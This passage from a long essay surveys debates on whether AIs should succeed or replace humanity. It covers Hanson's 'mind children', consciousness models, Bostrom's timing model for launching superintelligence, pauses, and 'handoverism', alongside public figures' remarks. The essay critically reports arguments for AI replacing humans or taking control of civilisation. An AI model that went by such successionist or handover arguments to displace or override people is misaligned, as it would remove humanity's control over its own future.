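The deepest disagreement is over whether an AI that shares our values could take humanity's place. Such an AI might keep our music, our jokes and our dislike of cruelty. The Transhumanist Declaration would count its well-being if it could feel, so a transhumanist could welcome it alongside humans. But if only the AI remained, everyone who had hoped for a longer life would be dead. One argument for accepting such a successor uses the example of a man who, after decades of living with a kind and thoughtful AI, would rather leave the world to it than have children. Many people might respect that choice, but it is about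 his own children and doesn't give him the right to make it for his neighbours.

People who reject the paperclip-maker still disagree about whether anyone will build it. Land thinks real intelligence would not stay tied to a pointless goal, and Verdon expects conscious minds to win any competition. Because neither expects anyone to build it, they can oppose precautions against it.

### Hanson's wider family

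Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks AIs are literally our descendants. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argued that people are mistaken to fear future AIs as they would an invading tribe, because these AIs do not yet exist as rivals and will come from us. He defined "genes" as whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, and held that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture rather than DNA. In his view, we are now passing on laughter, friendship, art and law to AIs, which will pass them on to the AIs they help to build.

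Some readers called this a metaphor. Hanson replied in a 2026 post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, with an argument from the general theory of natural selection:

- Selection favours things that tend to cause similar future things with the same tendency, whether or not DNA is involved.
- Those similar future things are, by definition, descendants.
- Advanced AIs will inherit our culture and behaviour and pass them on, so they are our descendants.
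- Evolved creatures are wary of rivals, even similar ones, and indulge their descendants, even different ones.

Hanson accepts the odd results of this definition. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, their movements are your descendants, though friction soon stops them. If your novel inspires other novels, those are your descendants too. He therefore ranks descendants, and considers the ones most worth indulging to be those that inherit more from us, need our support more, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He made this last trait a requirement when Faggella interviewed him for The Trajectory podcast, in the episode *Robin Hanson*, subtitled "A Successor Must be Adaptive".

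Hanson can define "descendant" this broadly, but the broader the definition, the less reason anyone has to care what counts as one. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a rebuttal of his earlier article, asks which lineage he means. A person carries several, including DNA, ideas and microbes, and by Hanson's definition the bacteria we excrete would count as our descendants. AIs that replaced us would continue our lineage of ideas but end our lineage of DNA.

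Even descent through DNA is not enough. A contagious cancer in dogs consists of cells descended from one dog that lived thousands of years ago. The tumour inherited more of that dog's DNA than the dog's puppies did, but that gives dogs no reason to value it. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their DNA. Hanson could say that they pass on their culture, but they usually love the child long before they have taught it anything.

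Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, add that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. AI companies deliberately choose which models to copy and what to change, unlike the selection that shaped our feelings about offspring. And even if selection did favour parents who indulged machines, that would only show that they leave more descendants, not that parents should indulge machines. Selection also favours people who never use contraception, but few of us consider that a reason to avoid it.

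Hanson's own ranking counts against replacement, because an AI that replaced humanity would do the greatest possible harm to our other descendants. In 2023 he compared AIs to people who leave Earth and settle space, and said some hostility to the settlers might make sense for people who expected their own descendants to do badly there. With AI, most parents could be in that position. His argument is a decent reason to raise AIs well and let them live beside us, but a poor reason to let them replace us.

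His better argument is that human values have changed enormously and will keep changing even without AI, so anyone who fears AIs for their strange values should also fear future humans. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, finds this uncomfortable but denies that it supports giving up influence over the future. If changing values would make the future worthless by our standards, we have a reason to try harder to influence it.

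Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith answers that nearly any being would be glad of whatever process gave it its values, including a being that wanted to maximise suffering. A fairer test is whether the Greeks would be glad of the change. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and he came to agree, the change would be good by his own standards. But Hanson thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed, so Hanson can't count on Aristotle's agreement.

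### Alexander's list

Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, can imagine being content with non-human heirs. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember us fondly, quarrel about politics, and make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious paperclip-maker kills everyone and erases the record of human history. He expects something in between, and lists what would affect whether he was content with it.

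The first requirement is consciousness. He thinks the loss might be total if it disappeared from the universe. He hopes it comes with any information processing clever enough to outcompete us, but fears it comes with only a few kinds. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, which AIs lack.

The second is individuality. Alexander would be more willing to hand over to a population of distinct AIs than to one mind. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model, but he isn't sure whether many copies working together would resemble a nation or a hive. The philosopher David Chalmers has since shown how hard it is to count them, because the individual a user talks to might be the model, one running copy on a particular machine, a single conversation, or something that persists across several conversations.

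Alexander also wants art, science, philosophy and curiosity to survive. Some science would survive under almost any goal, because even an AI that only makes paperclips needs physics. He is less hopeful about the arts. Much human art may come from a desire to show off, and our love of music may be an accident of how our brains are built. Training an AI ruthlessly for one purpose could remove both the desire and the love of music.

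A conscious, musical and curious AI could meet every condition on this list and still be cruel. Alexander responds by imagining a fleet of advanced aliens who also meet every condition but are coming to kill us for Earth's resources. He would fight them, and bets that even Larry Page would. He thinks beings who would take our lives and property by force are not as superior as they suppose. So he cares about how a successor comes to power as well as what it is like. This objection doesn't apply to Derek Shiller's version of succession, in which the last humans die peacefully of old age.

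### Evidence about consciousness

Whether an AI could meet Alexander's first condition is partly an empirical question. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey of the field, argues that experiments can narrow the plausible answers even though nobody knows why any physical process produces experience.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, trace much of the disagreement to different views about the level at which consciousness arises. They adapt an argument by the philosopher John Searle. A simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but a simulated calculator does add. If consciousness is like addition, running the right program is enough to produce it, so uploads and other AIs could be conscious. If it is like a hurricane, even a perfect simulation of a brain might feel nothing.

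They distinguish five levels on which consciousness might depend: outward behaviour, the computation a system performs, the physical cause and effect in its hardware, the self-maintenance of a living body, and that body's dealings with its surroundings. Their model combines them like this:

probability of consciousness = sum over the five levels of (credence that this level is the one that matters × probability that the system has what it takes at that level)

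Chandaria and colleagues applied the model to today's language models from two invented points of view. An optimist who gives each level equal credence gets 0.397, and a sceptic gets 0.005. If the optimist puts 80% of the credence on behaviour and computation, the result rises to 0.793. With 80% on the body and its surroundings, it falls to 0.099. These figures imply that the optimist thinks language models almost certainly pass on behaviour and computation and almost certainly fail at the other three levels. The total is therefore close to the credence the optimist gave behaviour and computation before looking at any AI. Chandaria and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as a measured range.

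New findings can still bring the optimist and the sceptic closer together. According to one leading theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely from a limited-capacity "workspace". Critics used to say that language models could have nothing similar, because signals pass through them in one direction. In 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of internal representations in current models that behaves somewhat like such a workspace. Researchers dispute how close the resemblance is, and the finding will not persuade anyone who thinks consciousness needs a living body.

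Shiller, who made the case for artificial replacement in 2017, has since worked on measuring whether AIs could benefit from it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators, such as whether a system has a model of itself. Experts rated the systems and the plausibility of each perspective. The evidence counted against consciousness in language models from 2024, lowering the median probability from about 0.17 to 0.08. It counted far more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. The language models tested are now two years old, and Shiller and colleagues urge caution about the exact probabilities.

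Verdon believes that consciousness comes with intelligence, and Chandaria and colleagues offer him some support. According to several theories, modelling oneself, monitoring one's own thinking and integrating information are signs of consciousness. These abilities also help a system cope with new problems, so more capable AIs may show more of the signs. But researchers chose these signs by studying intelligent animals, above all humans, so the overlap may come from how they chose them. There is also no AI that everyone agrees is conscious, so no one can check a test for AI consciousness against a known case.

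### Evidence about values

Hanson expects AIs to inherit our values because we train them on our culture and want them to fit into our society. Carlsmith thinks he moves too quickly from AIs fitting in to AIs sharing our values. An employee can fit in just for the salary. Hanson also relies on law and social pressure to keep AIs peaceful, but these might fail once AIs hold most of the power.

Research so far gives a mixed picture of the values of today's models. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they were pursuing a stable set of goals. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) summarises the result and adds that these goals do not simply mirror the training data. That would be a problem for Hanson, because it suggests that more capable AIs will have firmer values, but not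 necessarily ours.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi and Chowdhury, 2026) found significant inconsistency in even the most capable models and no sign that greater capability fixes it, although models did better when they had time to reason. This inconsistency makes it hard to predict what an AI would preserve if it were in charge, but it doesn't by itself make the AI's values alien, because human preferences are inconsistent too.

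Developers also can't simply add the values they want one at a time. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models towards a single value and measured how their other values shifted. If kindness and honesty affect each other in training, an AI that learns kindness may acquire a different version of honesty.

An AI that shares our values is still mostly hypothetical. Today's models can discuss friendship and justice fluently, but we would expect that from anything trained on human writing. Their behavior when they had power and nobody could correct them would be more useful evidence, but testing that at full scale would be reckless.

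### Preferring one's own kind

We could learn from better evidence whether an AI is conscious or cares about fairness, but not whether those traits are enough to make it an acceptable successor to humanity. In her LessWrong post *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery agrees that a theory of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. An AI could therefore pass every test on Alexander's list without giving her a reason to change her mind.

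Some readers objected that biology also gives people an urge to hurt their opponents, which they rightly restrain. But wanting human grandchildren need not harm anyone, as that urge does. A stronger objection is that people can come to love beings outside their family, so they might also love an artificial heir. In a separate discussion on LessWrong, one commenter felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. Panickssery doesn't claim that everyone must share her preference, only that most people do and can act on it together. The weakness of her position is that it gives an AI no reason to yield, because if each kind may fight for its own survival, machines may too.

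In a related argument on the forum, a salesman offers to replace a woman's beloved forest with plastic plants that have more of whatever she says she likes, such as greenness or birdsong. She refuses because she could never list everything she values about a real forest. One critic answered that she should picture a forest that really is better, with redwood-sized trees, fruit, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. Most people would love to visit it, but the critic did not want it to replace every forest on Earth, and many opponents of succession feel the same about AIs.

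In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions. The practice of asking what is right would then carry over from us, even if the answers changed. More reflection might bring the sides together, but it may not lead everyone to the same answers. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that neither present moral agreement nor past moral progress gives us reason to expect people to end up agreeing about what is good and acting on it. Panickssery and Shiller could both reflect at length and still disagree about whether the last generation of humans had lost anything that its heirs could not replace.

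## How fast, and who decides

People who agree about what should carry over from humanity can still disagree about how fast to go. Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky both want to keep living people alive, but More would continue developing AI, while Yudkowsky would stop. Simple arithmetic shows how this shared goal can support either position.

### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year. If superintelligence would end most of these deaths, each year of delay costs about 60 million lives. But delay might also save lives, because researchers could use the time to make superintelligence less likely to kill everyone. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a year's delay breaks even if it achieves this:

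cut in extinction risk = 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

Two people who both want to save as many lives as possible can disagree about a delay because they estimate the danger differently. Suppose a woman puts the risk of extinction at 1%. She should reject a two-year delay even if it would remove the risk completely, because about 120 million people would die as a result of waiting, more than the expected 82 million it would save. Her brother puts the risk at 50% and thinks a year's research would reduce it to 45%. He should want the delay, because it would save an expected 410 million lives, while 60 million people would die as a result of waiting.

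The calculation assumes that superintelligence would either stop most deaths everywhere or kill everyone, and that nobody finds another cure for aging first. It also counts every death equally, regardless of age. If superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, cutting the risk by just under 0.4 percentage points would be enough to justify waiting. A high starting risk also lowers the break-even figure, because some of the people who died waiting would have died in the launch anyway. A starting risk of 50% would by itself halve the figure.

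The most important assumption is that only people now alive count. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) also counts everyone who might live if humanity settled our supercluster, the surrounding group of galaxies. If ten billion people could live around each of its stars, every second of delay loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Extinction would lose far more than any realistic delay, so despite this reason to hurry, Bostrom thought cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a wait of more than 10 million years. For someone who counts only living people, the same reduction is worth a wait of about 16 months.

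Bostrom noted in the same paper that anyone who cares mainly about people now alive should put more weight on speed, because those people need advanced technology to arrive before they die. In 2026 he tried to work out how much more weight speed should get.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for existing people. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass. The operation might kill him, but without it he will soon die. Bostrom rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette because people can safely decline to play that game.

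Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any chance below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on a cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

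Few people who want a delay want it to last forever, so Bostrom also models *when* to launch. In this version, research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. The right moment comes when another year's research would no longer reduce the risk by enough to make up for that year's deaths:

best delay in years = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, and r is the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ after it (1 in 1,400). If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

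| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The model favours an early launch both when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little, and when it is very fast, because the research is soon done. The table doesn't show how much risk remains at launch. If the risk of killing everyone alive falls by 10% a year, the formula implies that the best policy for living people, if they wait at all, is to launch once that risk reaches about 19%, wherever it started.

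Several refinements change the numbers but not the general picture. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, and people who expect life after superintelligence to be much better should usually wait less. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. He therefore tentatively advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building superintelligence quickly and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before releasing it widely. An accelerationist who opposes all steering could accept only the advice to build quickly.

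### What the critics say

The paper dismayed some of Bostrom's admirers, who knew him for his warnings about extinction. The Swedish mathematician Häggström called its conclusion accelerationist in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks most ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000.

Part of the problem is that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, critics pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people love their parents too, and their parents need superintelligence soon. That is a fair answer about timing, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. If humanity went extinct, a grandmother who hopes for great-grandchildren would lose something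 that no number of extra years for her own parents could make up for.

Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only living people is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can usefully examine such parts one at a time.

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that we could treat the risk as the share of the population that superintelligence kills. Under the simple model, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would then be justified, provided the rest got their 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that. Defenders could say that a gamble shared equally is fairer than sacrificing most people for the benefit of a few, but if the shared gamble fails, nobody is left to benefit, so it is hard to see why it should be so much more acceptable.

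Other commenters thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to biotechnology, which might defeat aging without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, but noted that it has been slow so far. A transhumanist who fears AI could therefore fund aging research as well as campaign for a pause, since people would lose less by waiting if that research succeeded. Some commenters also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom's model leaves these out.

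Bostrom warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. One commenter predicted that people would quote it as if it did. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

### Making people smarter first

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on developing advanced AI. Their favourite idea for what to do next is to enhance human intelligence, so that enhanced researchers could work out how to align a superintelligence before anyone built one.

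*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a promising idea from one that would work. Alchemists could survive their mistakes, but a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would be better at noticing when they were fooling themselves. Such people would still have human brains and human emotions, whereas an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous.

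Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced people to compete with superintelligence. Another supplement, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, calls that project "doomed". Unlike Elon Musk, who wants brain implants to help people keep up with AI, they want AI development paused while people become cleverer.

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has made this his life's work. He spent seven years trying to make AI safe at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else is smart enough to do it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he applies the reversal test. He thinks making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger from AI, since making them less intelligent would not. But more intelligent people might also build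 dangerous AI sooner.

The plan would also take decades. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post about enhancing human intelligence, pointed out that a child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Yudkowsky and Soares would then give the enhanced researchers years or decades to solve the problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Häggström says Amodei expected it perhaps as soon as late 2026, or a few years later. If that forecast is even roughly right, children who are embryos today would still be in primary school when such AI arrived.

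Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should be so confident about the date, but he concedes in a 2026 *FAQ* that genetic enhancement would be "almost totally useless" if AI capable of taking over the world arrived within 15 years. He doubts that enhancing adults would be quicker, because nobody has a clear way to do it and each experiment on an adult brain might take months or years to produce a result.

He still thinks the work is worth hurrying. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that such an AI will arrive, given that it hasn't yet. The chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is

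0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

If more effort today let enhanced people make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, it would remove that 5%. Even at a 10% chance each year, the gain would be about 1%. These are large benefits for a field with so few people. But the calculation assumes that the AI would be catastrophic if it came first and that enhanced people would end the danger, so the expected benefit is smaller if either assumption is in doubt.

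Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to rely on AI arriving late. They say that their plan cannot run alongside AI development and must start with shutting down the AI companies. If we count the deaths that earlier AI could have prevented, a 30-year halt would lose about 1.8 billion lives, or 22% of the people now alive. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% could not justify the halt for the sake of living people, even if it removed the risk entirely. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, the halt would be worthwhile if it brought the risk below about 94%. Yudkowsky thinks that extinction is close to certain with today's methods, so by his estimate enhanced researchers would not have to reduce the risk much to make the wait worthwhile.

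Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They also want people to become more intelligent than any human has ever been, which is a clearly transhumanist goal. A transhumanist can therefore oppose accelerating AI without giving up any transhumanist goal. The commenter on *New cause area* preferred to build a safe AI first and use it to enhance people. That is also a transhumanist plan, and would suit anyone who thinks people can align AI without being enhanced first.

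### Who may take the risk?

Transhumanists usually want individuals to decide for themselves, but nobody can choose superintelligence only for herself. Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be making the choice for 8.2 billion people, including those who had said no.

Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He accepts that waiting for everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks it reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Supporters of speed can reply that people who die during a delay have not agreed to it either. That is true, so both sides would impose something on people without their consent. But that is a reason to ask people which risk they would rather take instead of letting a laboratory choose for them.

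People would want different launch dates even if they agreed about the facts. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, then according to his formula, someone who can expect to live another 8 years should want superintelligence now, while someone who can expect another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. A worldwide vote would therefore split partly by age.

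Bostrom is wary of giving the decision to governments. He fears that a national moratorium could exempt the military or become permanent. A strictly enforced worldwide ban would prevent developers from moving to another country, but its enforcers might acquire dangerous power. If enforcement were weak, the work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. Computer chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a ban, making AI's progress more sudden and riskier once the ban ended.

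Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading company to use its lead for extra safety work. This would need no new authority, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. He thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short. In a close race, a company that waits a year for safety tests may find that a rival has already launched. Leaving the decision to the market, as e/acc supporters want, could therefore rule out even the brief pause that Bostrom recommends.

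Enhancing humans first raises its own problem of consent. Bostrom describes Yudkowsky and Soares as proposing a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses", and they use nearly the same words. If governments bred such a team, they would be choosing its members' careers before birth, which is close to what Habermas feared. Benson-Tilsen would rather make enhancement available to any parents who want it and hope that some of the children take up the work. The version of *New cause area* on another site describes this vision as liberal, pluralistic and "deeply opposed to eugenics". His approach fits much better with the transhumanist belief in individual choice, though the children might choose other work.

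### Handing control to AI

Some people hope to escape these disputes by letting an aligned superintelligence decide. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco regard this as one of the better outcomes. Someone who builds AI at a large company told her he did not want permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but he saw no other option and feared extinction more. Teslo had lived in the city for only three weeks when she wrote this, so her conversations don't show how common the view is. She adds that most people she meets there want humanity to survive.

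Teslo calls the view "handoverism". People would live in comfort but no longer choose the direction of their civilisation. One of her examples is Scott Alexander, who wrote that if we built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. She asks how we could ever be sure that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover.

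Handing control to an AI might give individuals more freedom than they have now. A benevolent AI could cure aging and let everyone choose their own body, abilities and lifespan, which is most of what the Transhumanist Declaration asks for on behalf of individuals. But people would have no way to vote it out. They might still direct their own lives, as More wanted, but they would have lost control over their society. Someone who cares mainly about escaping death and disease could accept this, though Teslo could not, because she wants humanity to keep governing itself.

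Alexander's supporters could answer that a fully aligned AI would care about this wish too and might hand power back. People would then govern themselves only as long as the AI allowed it. An agreement to return power after a fixed period would meet part of Teslo's objection, but nobody could force the AI to honour it.

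## What prominent figures have said, and how widely each view is held

The people with the most power to speed up or slow down AI have rarely set out a theory of who should inherit the world. Others have sorted them into camps based on remarks they made in posts, interviews and, once, a courtroom. Most of these remarks answer only one or two of the questions that separate the views: who becomes posthuman, by what means, how fast and by whose decision, and what must carry over.

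### Larry Page and the "specieist" remark

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, who was then running Google, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future.

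The quarrel is well documented. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people for the New York Times, including two of the party guests. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument, had already described it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk repeated the story in court on 28 April 2026.

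The details of the quarrel are less certain. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* reports that Walter Isaacson's biography places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk also had an interest in telling the story, since he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. He testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist, but Metz and colleagues give a second motive, his anger at losing influence over the AI company DeepMind when Google bought it. None of these accounts comes from Page, and the much-quoted line that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution is Tegmark's summary of Page's position.

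If the reports are right, Page expected humans to merge with machines and competition to decide the winners. The insult suggests he did not think it mattered much whether the human species survived. But nobody reports him saying that humans should die out, and if he expected to merge with machines himself, he may have expected to be among the winners. Page could be called a supporter of merging, an accelerationist or a successionist, depending on which of his reported remarks we pick.

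### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk has described humanity as a bootloader at least three times, and his tone has changed. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes the first two posts. On 3 August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that humanity "increasingly appears" to be such a bootloader. He plainly disliked the forecast in 2014 but passed no judgement on it in the 2025 post, so we can't tell from that post whether he had come to welcome the outcome.

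Musk did make a judgement in the third post, on 5 October 2026, when he wrote that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was replying to a fan who had pointed out that he was already using the term "superintelligence" in 2014.

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI read the post as a claim that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was milder, presenting the post as a new version of an old warning from someone who still stresses AI's dangers.

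The bootloader metaphor implies that humans would lose control, but it leaves open whether they would survive. As Arena Magazine explains, a computer doesn't necessarily delete its bootloader once the operating system is running, but the bootloader has no further work to do. The same article, published before the October post, offers a gentler comparison with immigrants who gave up their old lives so that their descendants could have better ones. But the immigrants' descendants were their children, and successionists and their critics dispute whether AIs are ours in any sense that matters.

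Musk had given a longer explanation in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He predicted that humans would become "a very tiny percentage of all intelligence" and thought it foolish to assume they could control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He also said, "I'm very pro-human", and that he wanted to make sure humans were "along for the ride".

Musk plans to keep humans around by building an AI that wants to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be curious about where humanity was heading and would gain very few extra robots by eliminating humans. Patel objected that humans also want to understand the universe, but they haven't tried to spread chimpanzees across it. Musk answered that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. That example weakens his case, since the chimpanzees live in whatever space we leave them. Patel also asked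 why an AI should find humans more interesting than whatever it could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that a variety of minds is worth more than many identical robots. But an AI could create that variety without us.

Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. The best evidence for this is Musk's use of the word "ideally" when he said it would be good for intelligence, ideally including human intelligence and consciousness, to continue into the future. He seems to want humans to survive without making their survival a condition of success. That view is closer to successionism than his 2014 post was, but still far from wanting humans gone.

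He still supports merging too. In court he described Neuralink's goal as AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

### Altman on tools and replacements

Sam Altman seems to have changed his position. In 2017 he warned that people would have to merge with AI or risk being superseded by it. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". The Nation contrasts the two statements and suggests that he is trying to calm the public.

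The statements contrast less than they seem to, because they are about different things. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports the rest of the post, which was about employment. Altman called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term and expected people to find more fulfilling work. He was describing what AI should be for, and didn't say who should become posthuman. A brain implant could also be a tool that augments people, so the post doesn't retract the idea of a merge. Altman was still backing Merge Labs in 2026.

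Altman has been clearer that people should make the decisions. On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing. They also supported an international organisation that could help slow frontier development when necessary, which a strict accelerationist would oppose. In August, Altman told a podcaster that the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

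If he means these statements, they are incompatible with successionism. But he runs a company that sells AI, so he has good commercial reasons to make them, and the same June plan includes the goal of automating AI research. His statements are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI is willing to promise than of what he privately hopes for.

### Thiel's hesitation

The investor Peter Thiel is best known in this debate for hesitating when the columnist Ross Douthat suggested that he would prefer the human race to endure. In the interview, which the New York Times published on 26 June 2025, Douthat had just said that many people in AI hoped for a successor species or a merger of mind and machine. Thiel said "Uh" and "I don't know", and remarked that there were many questions implicit in that one. When Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said, "Yes."

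Critics focused more on Thiel's pause than on his answer. The Nation ran Heer's (2025) article about the interview under the line that Thiel and his friends "feel they no longer belong to our species". The hesitation is odd, but it can be explained without assuming that he wants anyone replaced. Thiel went on to say that he wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Someone who hopes for that might well wonder whether the resulting people would still count as the human race.

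Thiel rejected uploading as a substitute, saying "I'd rather have my body" and that he didn't want just a computer program that simulated him. So he wants living people to become posthuman by changing their bodies, while remaining the same people in living bodies. This makes him a transhumanist, though a fairly conservative one about what posthumans should be made of. Torres, a harsh critic of transhumanism, also finds no sign that Thiel wants separate AIs to replace us (*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, 2025).

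### Amodei on uploads and altered humans

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he expects AI to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. He thinks this might greatly lengthen lives and let people raise human intelligence or radically modify human biology. He hopes the results will be good "if responsibly done", but worries that attempts to make people smarter might also make them less stable or hungrier for power. He also thinks uploaded minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, but finds some of their risks "disquieting".

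The essay mentions these possibilities in a list of things that could go wrong even if AI goes well. They concern how people might become posthuman and the danger of doing so too quickly. Amodei shares some transhumanist hopes, but he doesn't say anyone has to become posthuman, and he puts more effort into the warnings.

Amodei also shows that a forecast can be a misleading guide to what the forecaster wants. In the same essay he wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humans invented the transistor, and that stopping it or even slowing it substantially was "fundamentally untenable". Nick Land or Richard Sutton could have written that, but Amodei wants humans to survive the arrival of AI and stay in charge, and most of his essay is about how they might. By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to coordinate on its pace.

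### Surveys on gene editing and brain implants

Pollsters have asked the public about the technologies far more often than about the philosophies. The Pew Research Center asked 2,537 American adults about gene editing in the spring of 2018, and included questions about brain implants in a survey of 10,260 in November 2021.

| Use | Year | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 2018 | 72% |
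| Gene editing to make the baby more intelligent | 2018 | 19% |
| Brain chip to help a paralysed person move | 2021 | 77% |
| Brain chip to process information faster and more accurately | 2021 | 13% |

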